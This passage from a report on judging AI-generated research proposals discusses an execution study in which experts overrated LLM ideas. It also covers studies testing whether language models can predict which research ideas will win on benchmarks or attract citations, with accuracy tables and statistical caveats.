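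Before execution, the LLM's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. They scored lower on all four afterwards, but this reversal could be due to chance, because the differences after execution are not significant when each idea counts once. However, the scores of the LLM's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, so the experts had overrated the LLM's ideas relative to the human ones.

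The reviews suggest why. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the experiments would succeed and considered whether the result would be interesting. After execution, almost all reviewers discussed the actual performance, and they noticed missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and unsuitable metrics that the earlier reviewers had overlooked.

Some of the LLM's plans were also unrealistic. One relied on a set of ethical dilemmas that did not exist. Six included human evaluation of the outputs, which the participants replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. For one of these, an early reviewer had praised the planned study with native speakers as a possible major contribution, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of manual evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions.

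For a tournament between automated systems, the more relevant question is whether the early scores could tell which of the LLM's ideas would do better. There is little sign that they could:

| Correlation between scores before and after | LLM ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

With 24 ideas, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.40 in either direction to stand out from chance, so even the −0.32 for excitement may be due to chance. A moderate relationship could also have gone undetected, because there were so few ideas and because random variation between reviewers pulls these correlations towards zero.

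The study tested experts' scores, not an LLM judge, so a judge might still predict results better than experts do. But a judge that reproduced the experts' scores perfectly would have made the same mistake of ranking the LLM's ideas well above the human ones. The 2024 tournament's comparison with Real Paper could contain the same kind of error. Comparisons between automated systems are less affected if every system's ideas are overrated by the same amount before they are tested, but a system that plans more ambitious experiments may see its scores fall further once someone runs them.

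### Predicting which idea will work

Published experiments provide many more results at a much lower cost. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of ideas that a paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. A language model read a description of each idea without the results and predicted which had won on more of the benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contained at least one idea published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model.

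A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both presentation orders. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% without special training, and reasoning models such as o3 did about the same or slightly better. A model that guessed independently in each order would be right in both only 25% of the time, so Wen and colleagues are too harsh in describing these results as no better than random guessing. If GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers on 80% of the pairs, for example, it was right on about 65% of those.

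Training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs raised its score to 77.0%. Training it to write out its reasoning first left it at 48.0%, perhaps because it learned from its own, often unsound reasoning. Access to the literature helped only when it drew on full texts. On 600 pairs, the untrained model scored 42.0% without papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of the full texts. Abstracts alone made it favour older ideas.

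Human experts also found the task hard. On 45 pairs of ideas from their own research areas, the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The seven-pair difference suggests that the system predicts better, but it could be partly luck. The result fits the execution study, where experts also could not tell from a description which ideas would work.

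The test closest to a proposal tournament used the ideas from the execution study, whose results were not yet public. The trained system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 47% to 78%.

A May 2026 successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan), used public leaderboards instead of comparisons within a paper. Its 11,488 pairs each had a specific benchmark as the goal, and it used the same strict scoring.

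| Model | Language benchmarks, 869 pairs (%) | Other fields, 705 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on outcomes | 77.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to reason | 71.4 | 49.1 |

A small model trained on past results beat GPT-5 by 16 points on language benchmarks, but this advantage disappeared in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. GPT-5 did no better when the two ideas in a pair differed widely in performance. It was right on 61.9% of the closest pairs and 56.0% of the most one-sided ones.

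Leaderboards are also an imperfect source. They combine results from different papers, so one method may have scored higher because it used a larger model or was tuned more carefully. Wen and colleagues therefore avoided pairs whose results came from different papers. In the later study, most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the most one-sided pairs. Mule and colleagues suggest this is partly because newer ideas often are stronger. The model trained to reason sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", even though the descriptions had no dates.

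Neither study included GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, so the judges in the 2026 tournament may predict results better than these figures suggest. Both studies also define success as a higher benchmark score, which matches the 2024 definition of expected effectiveness better than the 2026 one. A proposal to measure or explain something may have no benchmark score.

Significance could be judged by predicting how often other researchers will cite the work. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) trained a model to predict a paper's citations over five years from its title, abstract and date. For papers from 2021, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.62. Citations also depend on fashion and on the authors' reputation, so they are only a rough measure of significance. Li and Jacobson then used the model to steer an idea generator towards high-impact topics. The new ideas had no citations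 to count, so an LLM judge compared them with ideas from an unsteered generator, and it preferred the steered ideas by four to three.
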